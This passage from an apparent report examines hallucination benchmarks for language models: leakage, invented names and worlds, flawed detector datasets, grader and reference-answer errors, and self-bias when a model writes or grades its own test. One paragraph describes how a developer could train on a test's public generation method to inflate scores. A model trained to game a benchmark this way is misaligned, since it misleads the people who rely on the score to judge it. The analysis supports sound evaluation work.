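The generator could interpret the first two drafts because it had access to the source. PreciseWikiQA also guards against questions that depend on the source by requiring each one to make sense on its own, but AA-Omniscience also lets the generator revise a question before discarding it. Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many companies to keep the test hard.

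The result was 6,000 questions. When Jackson and colleagues published them in November 2025, only three of the 36 models they tested had more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first, with 36% right and about 31% wrong, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus (39%), but it was also wrong about 39% of the time, so its index was barely above zero. Larger models generally got more questions right, but they were not consistently better at abstaining from the rest.

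Newer models soon did much better.

| When | Version | Highest-scoring model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Original, 6,000 questions | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| First half of 2026 | Original | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| September 2026 | Original | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| Late October 2026 | v1.1, 3,000 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| Early December 2026 | v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 |

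Some of this improvement came from fewer wrong answers rather than more correct ones. On the results page that Jackson and colleagues maintained in the first half of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had 55% and 33. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 40 to about 22 per 100 questions, because the newer model abstained or gave a partial answer much more often when it would otherwise have been wrong.

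### The 2026 revision

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026, 11 months after releasing it. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ones that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones.

At most 3,000 of the original 6,000 questions can remain, and fewer if any of the current ones are new. Leaving aside the 600 published questions, the company therefore dropped at least 2,400 of the 5,400 private ones, or over 44%. It says it did so mainly because they had become too easy.

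Artificial Analysis reports that models scored only 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6, so most scores barely changed and a few fell a lot. Removing the easy questions alone would have lowered scores much more. Suppose a model got 50% of the original 6,000 questions right and 30% wrong and abstained on 20%, for an index of 20. If the company removed 2,400 questions that the model got right, 600 right answers, 1,800 wrong answers and 1,200 abstentions would remain, for an index of −33. The new and corrected questions must have made up for most of this drop, or many of the removed questions were easy only for the best models. Either way, outsiders can't tell from the average whether the new test measures the same thing as the old one.

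Artificial Analysis says that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so we can't conclude from the rise from 44 to 48 between September and October that the best model had improved. Measuring how the version affects a model's score requires running the model on both. At the launch of version 1.1, the company had results for 86 models, which at 3,000 questions each is 258,000 answers to grade.

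The smaller test is also less precise within a topic because it averages 71 questions per topic, down from 143. For a model that is wrong 4% of the time, this widens the margin of error on a topic from about 3 to about 4.6 percentage points, so a hospital can learn even less from one topic.

Like the questions, the grader needs upkeep. Artificial Analysis has changed it twice in 2026, the first time because Google was retiring the model it used. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna. A new grader may judge borderline answers differently, which would shift the scores of models that haven't changed. The accuracy of both Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high setting rose from 39% at launch to 41% on the results page from early 2026. That is more than repeated runs on the same questions would normally produce. A change of grader could explain it, but so could corrected reference answers or changes to the models.

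Automatic publication can also introduce errors. The same results page listed Claude 4.1 Opus as having the lowest wrong-when-not-correct rate, at 0%, although its rate at launch had been 48%. The model was missing from the page's accuracy figures, so the 0% probably reflected missing data.

Automation has thus removed the work of writing the questions, but someone still has to notice which ones have become too easy, find the faulty ones, choose new sources, replace a retired grader and re-run old models. Even then, the new version may not stay hard for long. By early December, less than six weeks after the revision, the best score had risen from 48 to 67. Artificial Analysis now puts the leading model's accuracy at 79%, compared with 67% for the most accurate model on the original test in September.

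Leakage can't easily explain that jump, since the questions are private and partly new. Across the 86 models, scores on the new public sample and on the private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. Testers can use these figures as a baseline when they later check whether the public questions have leaked.

### New questions about old facts

Generating new questions prevents models from having memorised them, but models may still have been trained on the documents used to write them, as with private tests. The table shows what each design does about the three routes that depend on how the questions are made.

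| Test | Item | Source document | Familiar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | Mostly closed by new questions in each run | Open on purpose | Open |
| AntiLeakBench | Closed until a newer model trains on the questions | Closed if nobody published the fact before the cutoff | Open, because the templates stay the same |
| KGHaluBench | Mostly closed by random subjects and facts | Open | Open, because there is one template |
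| HalluHard | Open for any published opening question, harder for follow-ups | Open | Open |
| AA-Omniscience | Mostly closed by keeping questions private | Open | Open |

A generator that writes 5,000 questions about well-known pages will sometimes, by coincidence, produce one that is already on a quiz site. Runs of PreciseWikiQA also overlap. Each run uses 500 pages from each of ten bands, out of 44,754 pages in all, so on average at least one page in nine should come up again in the next run, though usually with a different section. Follow-up questions in a conversation are better protected, because if they respond to what the model has just said, nobody can have published the whole exchange in advance.

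A developer could also train a model on questions generated by a test's method, rather than on the test's own questions. Bang and colleagues have published their code, so a developer could generate questions from every section of all 44,754 pages and train a model on them. The model would then score well on any future run. It would know those pages better, but its score would no longer measure how reliably it recalls the rest of its training data. A developer who has KGHaluBench's template could do the same by filling it in for every subject in the graph.

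The other two routes depend less on how the questions are made. None of these tests requires a prediction, and a model can look up answers only if the tester lets it search. AntiLeakBench already includes the answer in the text it gives the model.

As with the genomics test described earlier, the chance that a model has trained on the source documents is a fault in a test of reasoning, but not in a test of recall. Testers can't always remove that chance by switching to newer documents. If a question asks about last month's ruling without the ruling attached, the model couldn't have learned the answer in training and can only abstain or guess. A test made entirely of such questions therefore measures whether the model abstains when it should, not how well it recalls what it has read. The test also stops working as soon as a model trains on that month's news.

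## Testing with invented names, invented worlds and altered answers

Testers can make up their own material instead of continually finding new facts. They can ask about something that doesn't exist, write documents about an imaginary company, or turn a correct answer into a false one. They already know the right response, so they don't need an expert or a trusted source. But each technique measures something narrower than how often a model hallucinates about real subjects.

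### Names for things that don't exist

For NonExistentRefusal, a part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues invented animals, medicines, shops and other things, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, and asked models to describe them. Because none of these things exist, any description counts as a hallucination.

A program makes the first set of names by swapping words between real ones. It takes the names of animals, plants and bacteria from ITIS, a database of species names, and the names of drugs from a list of about 250,000 medicines. It then checks that each new name isn't in the source it was drawn from, and keeps 2,000 names in each of the four categories. The check is quick but incomplete, because the database has about 145,000 records and scientists have named around two million species. A new name could therefore occasionally belong to a real species.

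Language models generate the second set of invented names, which covers businesses, events and products. A model can often identify a name it made up as fictional, which would give it an unfair advantage when tested. Bang and colleagues therefore have two models generate names and a third combine them, with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo taking turns in each role. They then use a web search to remove any name already in use, which leaves 1,950.

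Each question uses one of ten wordings, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" Llama 3.1 70B then judges whether the reply treats the invented thing as real, and its judgements agreed with people's 95% of the time. The table shows how often six of the 13 models accepted an invented name and how often they declined to answer PreciseWikiQA's questions about real Wikipedia topics.

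| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted names proposed by models | Average | Declined real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 13% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 37% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 41% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 42% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 86% | 8% |

Bang and colleagues' table clearly shows that all 13 models accepted the mixed names more often, although their discussion states the reverse. The models' mistake is understandable, because a mixed species name looks just like the name of an obscure real species, and no model can be expected to know every species.

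The models that did well on invented names mostly also declined many real questions. If we rank all 13 models by how rarely they accepted an invented name and by how often they declined a Wikipedia question, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score on NonExistentRefusal.

A better measure is how much more often a model declines when the subject is invented. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions, which are about real subjects, and rejected 87% of the invented names, a difference of 4 percentage points. GPT-4o declined 4% and rejected 58%, a difference of 54 points, so it seems much better at telling real subjects from invented ones, even though it accepted three times as many invented names. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia questions ask for exact details, while the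 questions about invented names ask for a general description. Llama 3.1 8B also got only 9% of the Wikipedia questions right, so it may often have been right to decline.

A model can also reject invented names without detecting that they are invented. The Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or not, so their refusals to describe invented drugs don't show whether they could distinguish those drugs from real ones.

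### How the wording and the names affect the rate

A larger test shows how much the result depends on how a question is worded. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "entermolecule chemistry" combines parts of "enteric", "macromolecule" and "nuclear chemistry". On average, six widely used small models failed to abstain 16% of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Asking what something means implies that it exists, and the models often answered as if it did. People who come across an unfamiliar term usually ask what it means, so the higher figure is probably closer to what they would experience.

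Models differed even more, with Gemma 3 12B failing to abstain 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7%. But Jung and Gonen found that models which often abstained on invented concepts tended to abstain on real ones too, the same pattern as in HalluLens.

Some of PhantomBench's invented terms are easy to interpret, which makes the scoring doubtful. For example, levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model could reasonably explain the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin reaction to the drug. PhantomBench would count this as a hallucination, because it counts any reply other than an abstention as one.

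Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to test systematically. People who rated a sample found the invented terms as plausible and specific as rare real terms. They found the invented names of events and works less specific than real ones, so the case for using them as substitutes is weaker.

A hospital can use a test like this to see what a model does when a nurse mistypes a drug name or asks about a treatment that someone made up online, but not to measure how often the model gives the wrong dose of a real drug.

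### When an invented name stops being unknown

A model that has trained on a published list of invented names may look better or worse than it is. Jung and Gonen therefore provide a procedure for making new names instead of a fixed list, and HalluLens generates new names for each evaluation.

An invented name can also become a real one. HalluLens, for example, includes an invented Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and someone could open a bookstore with that name. A check that a name doesn't exist is valid only for the date and the collection searched. Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. Dolma was the pretraining data for OLMo-7B, one of the models they tested, so for that model they searched the actual training text. Other models were trained on other text, which may contain names that Dolma lacks.

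### Documents about an invented world

Companies often want to know whether a model invents things when it answers from their documents. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, built a test for this called RIKER. It starts from the correct answers, whereas most tests start from documents and work out the answers from them.

A program first fills a database with made-up people, properties and companies and the relationships between them. It then writes leases, sales reports and staff evaluations by inserting these facts into templates that vary in style and order. The same people appear in different documents, so an agent who closes a lease can also appear in a sales report and a staff evaluation. The program then generates questions and gets the answers from the database. It needs only a database query to find the total rent owed to one landlord in a given month, even if the leases are scattered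 among hundreds of documents. No language model writes the documents or grades the answers.

About half the questions ask for a fact from one document, and about 40% require combining several documents. The rest test for hallucination by asking about something the documents don't contain, so any specific answer is made up. Some ask about a person whose name the program kept out of every document. Others ask for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets.

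In a follow-up experiment, Roig tested ten models on equal numbers of questions about facts that were present and facts that were missing. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Correct when the fact was present | Invented an answer when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |
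| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 45.0% |
| Granite-4-Small | 67.5% | 54.5% |

Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting invention are distinct abilities. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the two best models at finding facts, were about equally good at it, but DeepSeek-V3.1 invented answers eight times as often. Across all ten models, however, the two abilities mostly went together, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. These results suggest that skill at finding facts is a good guide to roughly how well a model resists invention, but a poor way to choose between the top models.

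The length of the documents can matter more than the choice of model. When the documents totaled about 32,000 tokens, GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10% of the questions about facts missing from them. The rate rose to 23% at 128,000 tokens and 79% at 200,000, a length the model nominally supports. Companies should therefore test a model with as much text as they plan to give it.

Some of the rates in the main experiment come from very few questions. The shortest set had only 11 about missing facts. Qwen3-Next-80B invented answers to these 41% of the time, compared with 10% on the 30 such questions in the middle set and 20% on the 600 in the follow-up. GLM-4.5's perfect score in the shortest set also comes from just 11 questions. Roig ran every question eight times, but, as with Full Fact's daily questions, repeats add much less information than new questions would.

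Regenerating the whole invented world changed scores less. Roig created four sets of documents from different random seeds and ran four models on each. Overall accuracy varied by 1.5 percentage points for the two best models and by 6.1 for the weakest. A tester can therefore replace a leaked set and get similar scores, at least for strong models.

### Family trees in PhantomWiki

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an imaginary population. A program generates family trees and friendships, gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby, and writes a short article about each person from templates. It then chains relationships into questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" A logic program works out every correct answer from the underlying facts.

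Gong and colleagues tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles instead of using templates, which would have made them more natural, but the model introduced factual errors. Such an error defeats the purpose of the method because the article then contradicts the answer the program worked out. Templates avoid this problem but produce unnatural sentences like "The job of David is a farmer."

The models tested are now old. With all the articles and examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 51% for a population of 50 and 41% for a population of 500. It did almost perfectly on the easiest questions and got worse as questions required longer chains of reasoning. The score falls for missing names as well as wrong ones, so it isn't a hallucination rate.

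Gong and colleagues argue that PhantomWiki resists leakage because it can generate so many different worlds. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and each pair can be friends or not, which already gives more than $10^{368}$ possible friendship networks. No model could have memorised a useful share of them. But the templates stay the same, so a developer could still train a model on the test's method, as with PreciseWikiQA. Gong and colleagues leave tests of PhantomWiki's resistance to leakage for future work.

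### The same world with real and invented names

A low score on a test set entirely in an invented world is hard to interpret, because the model may reason badly or may just lack the background knowledge it would normally use. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) address this in *SynthWorlds* by writing documents about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata in two versions, one with the real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Everything else in the documents and questions stays the same.

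If a model scores $P_R$ in the world with real names and $P_S$ in the invented one, the difference

$$KA = P_R - P_S$$

measures how much its existing knowledge helps. Without any documents, models scored about 20 points in the real world and close to zero in the invented one, so the renaming does prevent them from answering from memory.

Gu and colleagues then let the models search the documents. A single search before answering raised scores in both worlds but widened the gap slightly, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively. The search step, which itself relied on a language model, contributed to the gap because it found the right documents less often when the names were unfamiliar. A company that tests its search system on invented documents could therefore underestimate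 how well the system works on familiar subjects.

When Gu and colleagues gave the models the right documents along with some irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared or reversed. They suggest that what the models had learned about the real world could interfere with their use of the text, which can't happen with an invented name like Caleb Ardent. The same problem appears in AntiLeakBench, where models gave outdated answers when they had learned an earlier fact that conflicted with the document.

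RIKER and PhantomWiki test whether a model reads a text accurately and reports when information is missing. They can't test whether it falls back on outdated training data, because no model has been trained on an older version of a lease that a program has just made up. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model will follow this year's drug guideline after being trained on last year's. Testing it with an invented guideline for an invented drug would make the model look safer than it is.

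These tests also can't measure a model's knowledge of a real field. A model could find the rent in every fictional lease and still be wrong about tenancy law. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for real use, and notes that the test's documents have no scanning errors, contradictions or specialist jargon.

### Turning correct answers into false ones

Altered answers are instead used to test hallucination detectors, which are programs that estimate whether an answer is a hallucination so that a company can block it or warn the user. To test a detector, researchers need answers already labelled as correct or hallucinated. Collecting a model's real mistakes and having experts label them is slow, so researchers often take a correct answer and have a language model write a false version of it.

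HaluEval made this approach popular in 2023, using ChatGPT to generate the pairs of answers. MedHallu applies it to medicine, using GPT-4. GPT-4 was given the reference answer when it wrote the pairs, which makes it easier to write a wrong answer that is close to the correct one.

Such a collection can't be used to measure how often a model hallucinates, because its designers decide how many of the answers are false. They usually choose half, which also makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. In a collection of 250 false and 250 correct answers, it flags 225 false answers and 25 correct ones, so 90% of its warnings are right. If a model hallucinates in 4% of 1,000 answers, the same detector flags 36 hallucinations and 96 correct answers, so only 27% of its warnings are right.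 Anyone who used the share of flagged answers as the hallucination rate would get 13% instead of 4%.

### When the prompt contains the answer

The false answers also shouldn't be easy to spot from superficial features such as length, but those in HaluEval QA are about five times as long as the correct ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes a more basic problem, found by testing 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of questions about court cases), the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. Many of the detectors read the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. If that text includes the correct answer, a detector can succeed by picking up on the difference between the two answers, without detecting any uncertainty in the model.

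To see how much this could help, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a simple baseline that ignores the model and counts the distinctive words the false answer shares with the correct one. The table uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare this baseline with two detectors that read a model's internal numbers, SAPLMA from 2023 and the researchers' own DRIFT. The scores are AUCs, as for the leakage detectors, so guessing gives 0.5.

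| Dataset | Both answers in the prompt | Word comparison | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Court cases | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | No | Not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The word comparison uses the correct answer, so it can't be fairly compared with a detector that has to work without one. Its score of 0.98 on HaluEval shows that the text in the prompt was enough to predict the labels almost perfectly. Two other detectors scored 1.00 on both HaluEval and MedHallu.

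The clearest evidence of inflated scores comes from rerunning DRIFT on HaluEval with answers that the model wrote freely. DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, which removed about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. At 0.62, it rates a correct answer as more suspicious than a hallucinated one 38% of the time.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also put the inflation at up to 0.43, but that figure seems to come from comparing a combination of detectors with a single detector, rather than from testing one detector with and without the answers in the prompt. On MedHallu, combining four detectors raised the AUC by 0.43 over the best of the four alone.

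They conclude that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations comes from how the datasets were built. Their results support this for a few methods. Many of the others, including SAPLMA, did little better than guessing on HaluEval even with both answers in the prompt, so the flaw can't have inflated their scores there.

### What the detectors could still do

Results differed greatly between the two datasets that had no answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, DRIFT and SAPLMA, both trained on labelled examples, each averaged an AUC of 0.88 across 12 models. Most methods that needed no labels did much worse, and SelfCheckGPT, which has a model answer ten more times and looks for contradictions, averaged 0.56.

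RAGTruth is closer to how companies use these systems. A model given source passages wrote its answers, and human experts then labelled them. DRIFT and SAPLMA both did slightly worse than guessing on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, although their table includes one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

Cues in HaluBench's text may partly explain the good results on it. The paper describes the word comparison as no better than guessing on datasets without answers in the prompt, but its main table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. A version of DRIFT trained on HaluEval reached 0.73 on HaluBench, while versions trained on the other four datasets scored between 0.31 and 0.59, so HaluBench may share some of HaluEval's cues.

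Other figures in the paper conflict too. DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another, and the citation for MedHallu is to a paper on a test named MedHallBench. The rerun on HaluEval is good evidence that putting the answers in the prompt can inflate a detector's score. The exact scores on the other datasets are less certain, and a hospital choosing a detector would do better to try it on answers that its own model wrote and its staff checked.

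## Errors and bias that generated tests bring in

The generator and the grader of a generated test both make mistakes. Some raise every model's measured hallucination rate by a similar amount, while others favor the model that wrote or graded the test.

### Wrong reference answers

Bang and colleagues had people check 250 of PreciseWikiQA's generated reference answers against the Wikipedia text they came from. The checkers judged 243 (97.2%) correct and two partly correct. The other five apparently couldn't be verified from the text. The paper gives their share as 0.02%, but it must mean 2%.

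An error rate of 2.8% makes little difference to a poor model's score but a large difference to a good one's. Suppose a model answers every question and is wrong 4% of the time. A perfect grader marks all of its wrong answers as wrong, but also 2.8% of its right ones, because they don't match a faulty reference answer. If $e$ is the model's true error rate and $r$ the share of faulty reference answers, the apparent rate is

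$$e+r(1-e)=0.04+0.028\times0.96\approx0.067.$$

The model appears to be wrong 6.7% of the time, but 40% of these apparent errors are errors in the test. This assumes that a wrong answer never matches a faulty reference answer.

| True error rate | Apparent error rate | Share of apparent errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 46.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 22.2% | 10% |
| 4% | 6.7% | 40% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 73% |

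Faulty reference answers account for a larger share of apparent errors as models improve, because a better model makes fewer errors of its own while the number of faulty answers stays the same. They also make progress look slower. If the model halved its error rate from 4% to 2%, its apparent rate would fall only from 6.7% to 4.7%.

Because Bang and colleagues checked only 250 answers, the true share of faulty ones could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.7%. The model in the example would then appear wrong 5.3% to 9.4% of the time.

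Questions written by people contain errors too. Human trainers wrote SimpleQA's questions and reference answers, and a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions as a check. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, estimates the test's error rate at around 3%, about the same as PreciseWikiQA's. But the HalluLens checkers compared each answer only with its source text, so they could miss a mistake in Wikipedia or a question with a second correct answer. Someone who looks for the answer independently is more likely to notice either problem.

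A later clean-up of SimpleQA suggests that such problems are common. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the remaining questions from 1,218 to 1,073, or by 12%, at the stage that reconciled conflicting sources. Some of the removed questions may have had correct answers. A question generated from a single document has no second source that could reveal a conflict.

One mistake in a source can also affect many questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older tests repeated across many generated variants, because the people who built the new tests had assumed the old answers were correct. Similarly, an outdated dose in a hospital guideline could lead to wrong reference answers for several generated questions.

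### What physicists found in physics tests

Errors in a test can account for most of a strong model's apparent mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields from six tests. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong on every attempt at 98 questions. The reviewers attributed 86 of these to a faulty question or reference answer, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. Across all six tests, they attributed 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model.

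These figures overstate the share of errors that comes from the tests, because for four of the six tests the reviewers looked only at questions the model had missed on every attempt. A faulty reference answer usually produces a miss every time, but an unreliable model sometimes answers correctly, and the reviewers did not check those questions in these four tests.

The results on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, don't have this problem because the reviewers examined all 50 questions. They repaired 29 and dropped one, after which GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% with the same grader. Expert researchers had written the test by hand, so these results show that expert authorship alone doesn't make reference answers reliable, but they aren't evidence that generated tests are worse.

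### Mistakes by the grader

Even with perfect reference answers, the grader can misjudge a reply. In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 70B recognised abstentions correctly 96.7% of the time and told right answers from wrong ones 95.6% of the time. If it misjudges right and wrong answers equally often, the model in the example now appears wrong

$$0.067\times0.956+0.933\times0.044\approx10.5\%$$

of the time, more than two and a half times its true rate.

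The grader's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it more often rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones. If its only mistakes were accepting wrong answers, the apparent rate would be below 6.7%. A tester therefore needs to know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake.

Newer graders seem somewhat better. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of the model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 with 3,212 judgements by 11 people. The model, which was given the reference answer, agreed with the people 97.5% of the time. At that accuracy, the apparent rate in the example would be 8.9%.

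A model that grades one kind of question accurately may not grade another as well. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Nemotron's verdicts as the standard and found that Gemma 3 12B graded an easy multiple-choice science test with 99.7% accuracy, but SQuAD-v2, a test of finding answers in a passage, with only 81.1%. Long replies are even harder to grade. In LongWiki, the automatic verdicts on individual claims matched people's only 76.8% of the time, partly because the program looking for evidence found no relevant passage for 15.4% of the claims, although people could find one in Wikipedia.

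Some tests grade answers with fixed rules instead of a model, which avoids favoritism but often rejects correct answers. On a physics question about the tension in a rope, one such program gave GPT-5.6 Sol no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. Rule-based grading can also change how models rank. On multiple-choice tests, it lowered Qwen3 32B by an average of nearly 18 places among 36 models, mostly because the program failed to match correct answers.

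Graders in hallucination tests must also identify abstentions, which adds another risk of error. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test modelled on SimpleQA, reports that the original grading instructions were too lenient. The grader often counted replies that were irrelevant or had broken down into gibberish as abstentions, which lowers the measured hallucination rate. The Korean team added examples of such replies to the instructions.

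If mistakes by the generator and the grader don't depend on which model is being tested, they inflate the rates but mostly don't change the ranking. They can change it when scores are close. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), about tests of identifying a word's meaning in context, points out that a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order when the leading systems are within a point of each other. Mistakes that favor a particular model are more likely to change the ranking.

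### When a model writes and grades its own test

Self-bias is the advantage a model gains on a test that it wrote or grades. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured it in Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them scored the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues then ranked the translations of each text by score, with 1 as the best rank.

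They define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the others:

$$\text{bias}_i=\theta_{i,i}-\frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o\neq i}\theta_{i,o},$$

where $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the test written and graded by model $o$, and $|M|$ is the number of models. A negative value means that a model ranks itself better than the others rank it.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
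|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | −0.55 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude did so by the widest margin of the three, though it came last on both of the others' tests. Every model showed self-bias in every language, except for Gemini in Kurdish, where the self-bias was close to zero.

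Xu and colleagues also tested the models' two roles, writing texts and grading translations, separately. They used an independent metric to score translations of the texts the models had written, and had the models grade translations of texts written by people.

| Model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grading only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
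| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

They conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. Adding the grading role significantly increased the bias of all three models compared with writing alone. But Gemini and GPT were more biased when they only graded than when they did both, so the evidence for compounding is strongest for Claude. This comparison is rough because the grading-only test used different texts, but the figures suggest that grading contributes more to the bias than writing does.

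Xu and colleagues attribute the writing bias to repetitive, recognisable text. In languages a model handles poorly, it reuses a narrow set of phrases, which it may then translate better than other models do. Repetition was severe in 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba, with one word sometimes recurring dozens of times. But only 6% of GPT's texts were this repetitive, and its writing bias was larger, so severe repetition can't be the whole explanation.

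One way to reduce self-bias is to generate about four times as many texts as needed and keep those least similar to one another. Compared with keeping the most similar texts, this significantly reduced self-bias for Gemini, Claude and GPT when the models only wrote the texts. When they also graded, it reduced self-bias for Gemini and Claude but made no significant difference for GPT, whose bias went from −0.28 to −0.27.

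Another way to reduce self-bias is to write the test in a language the models know well. Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in open-ended chat tasks as near zero for English and Korean prompts. That description fits Gemini and Claude, but GPT's self-bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba.

The method was more reliable when strong models ranked clearly weaker ones. Gemini, GPT and Claude all put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third, although GPT placed Qwen lower than the other two did. A company could therefore use a leading model to choose among much weaker open models, but shouldn't use it to decide whether that model beats its closest rivals.

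### Why wrong answers favor their author

Xu and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so they used the other models' opinions as a stand-in for quality. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, instead used tests with definite answers and compared each model's results on its own test with its results on one written by people. Because tests differ in difficulty, they divided the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

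$$B=\frac{a_{\text{own}}}{\bar a_{\text{own}}}-\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{\bar a_{\text{human}}}.$$

A model that gets 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, has a relative score of 1.10. If it is exactly average on the human-written test, its self-bias is 0.10. A positive value means that the model favors itself, unlike in Xu and colleagues' measure. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

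Yuan and colleagues then isolated three possible causes. They measured the effect of style by having each model reword human-written questions. They measured the effect of topic by having OpenAI's o3-mini, as a stand-in for people, reword and answer the model's own questions. They measured the effect of wrong reference answers by keeping the human-written questions but using the model's answers as the reference. Wrong reference answers accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

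The reason is that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose one model answers a question with "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20% of the time, and another does the reverse. A model that writes the reference answer and later takes the test agrees with itself $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time, but with the other model only 32% of the time. This holds whichever city is correct. Yuan and colleagues prove the general case for $T$ models, where model $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$. Average agreement with a model's own reference answers exceeds average agreement with reference answers from the whole group by

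$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y\big(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\big)^2,$$

which is never negative.

Some models did relatively worse on most generated tests, including those written by other models. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to leakage of the human-written tests, which would have raised these models' scores on them. ConStat, a method for detecting leakage, flagged DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B in both mathematics and language understanding, and two other models in language understanding only.

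This explanation is plausible, but ConStat doesn't confirm it independently. ConStat uses a model's scores on generated tests to predict its score on the human-written test, and treats a higher score than predicted as a sign of leakage. A model that was worse at generated questions for some other reason might show the same pattern. If the human-written tests did leak, they are also a poor baseline for measuring self-bias, which will look larger than it is in models that hadn't seen them.

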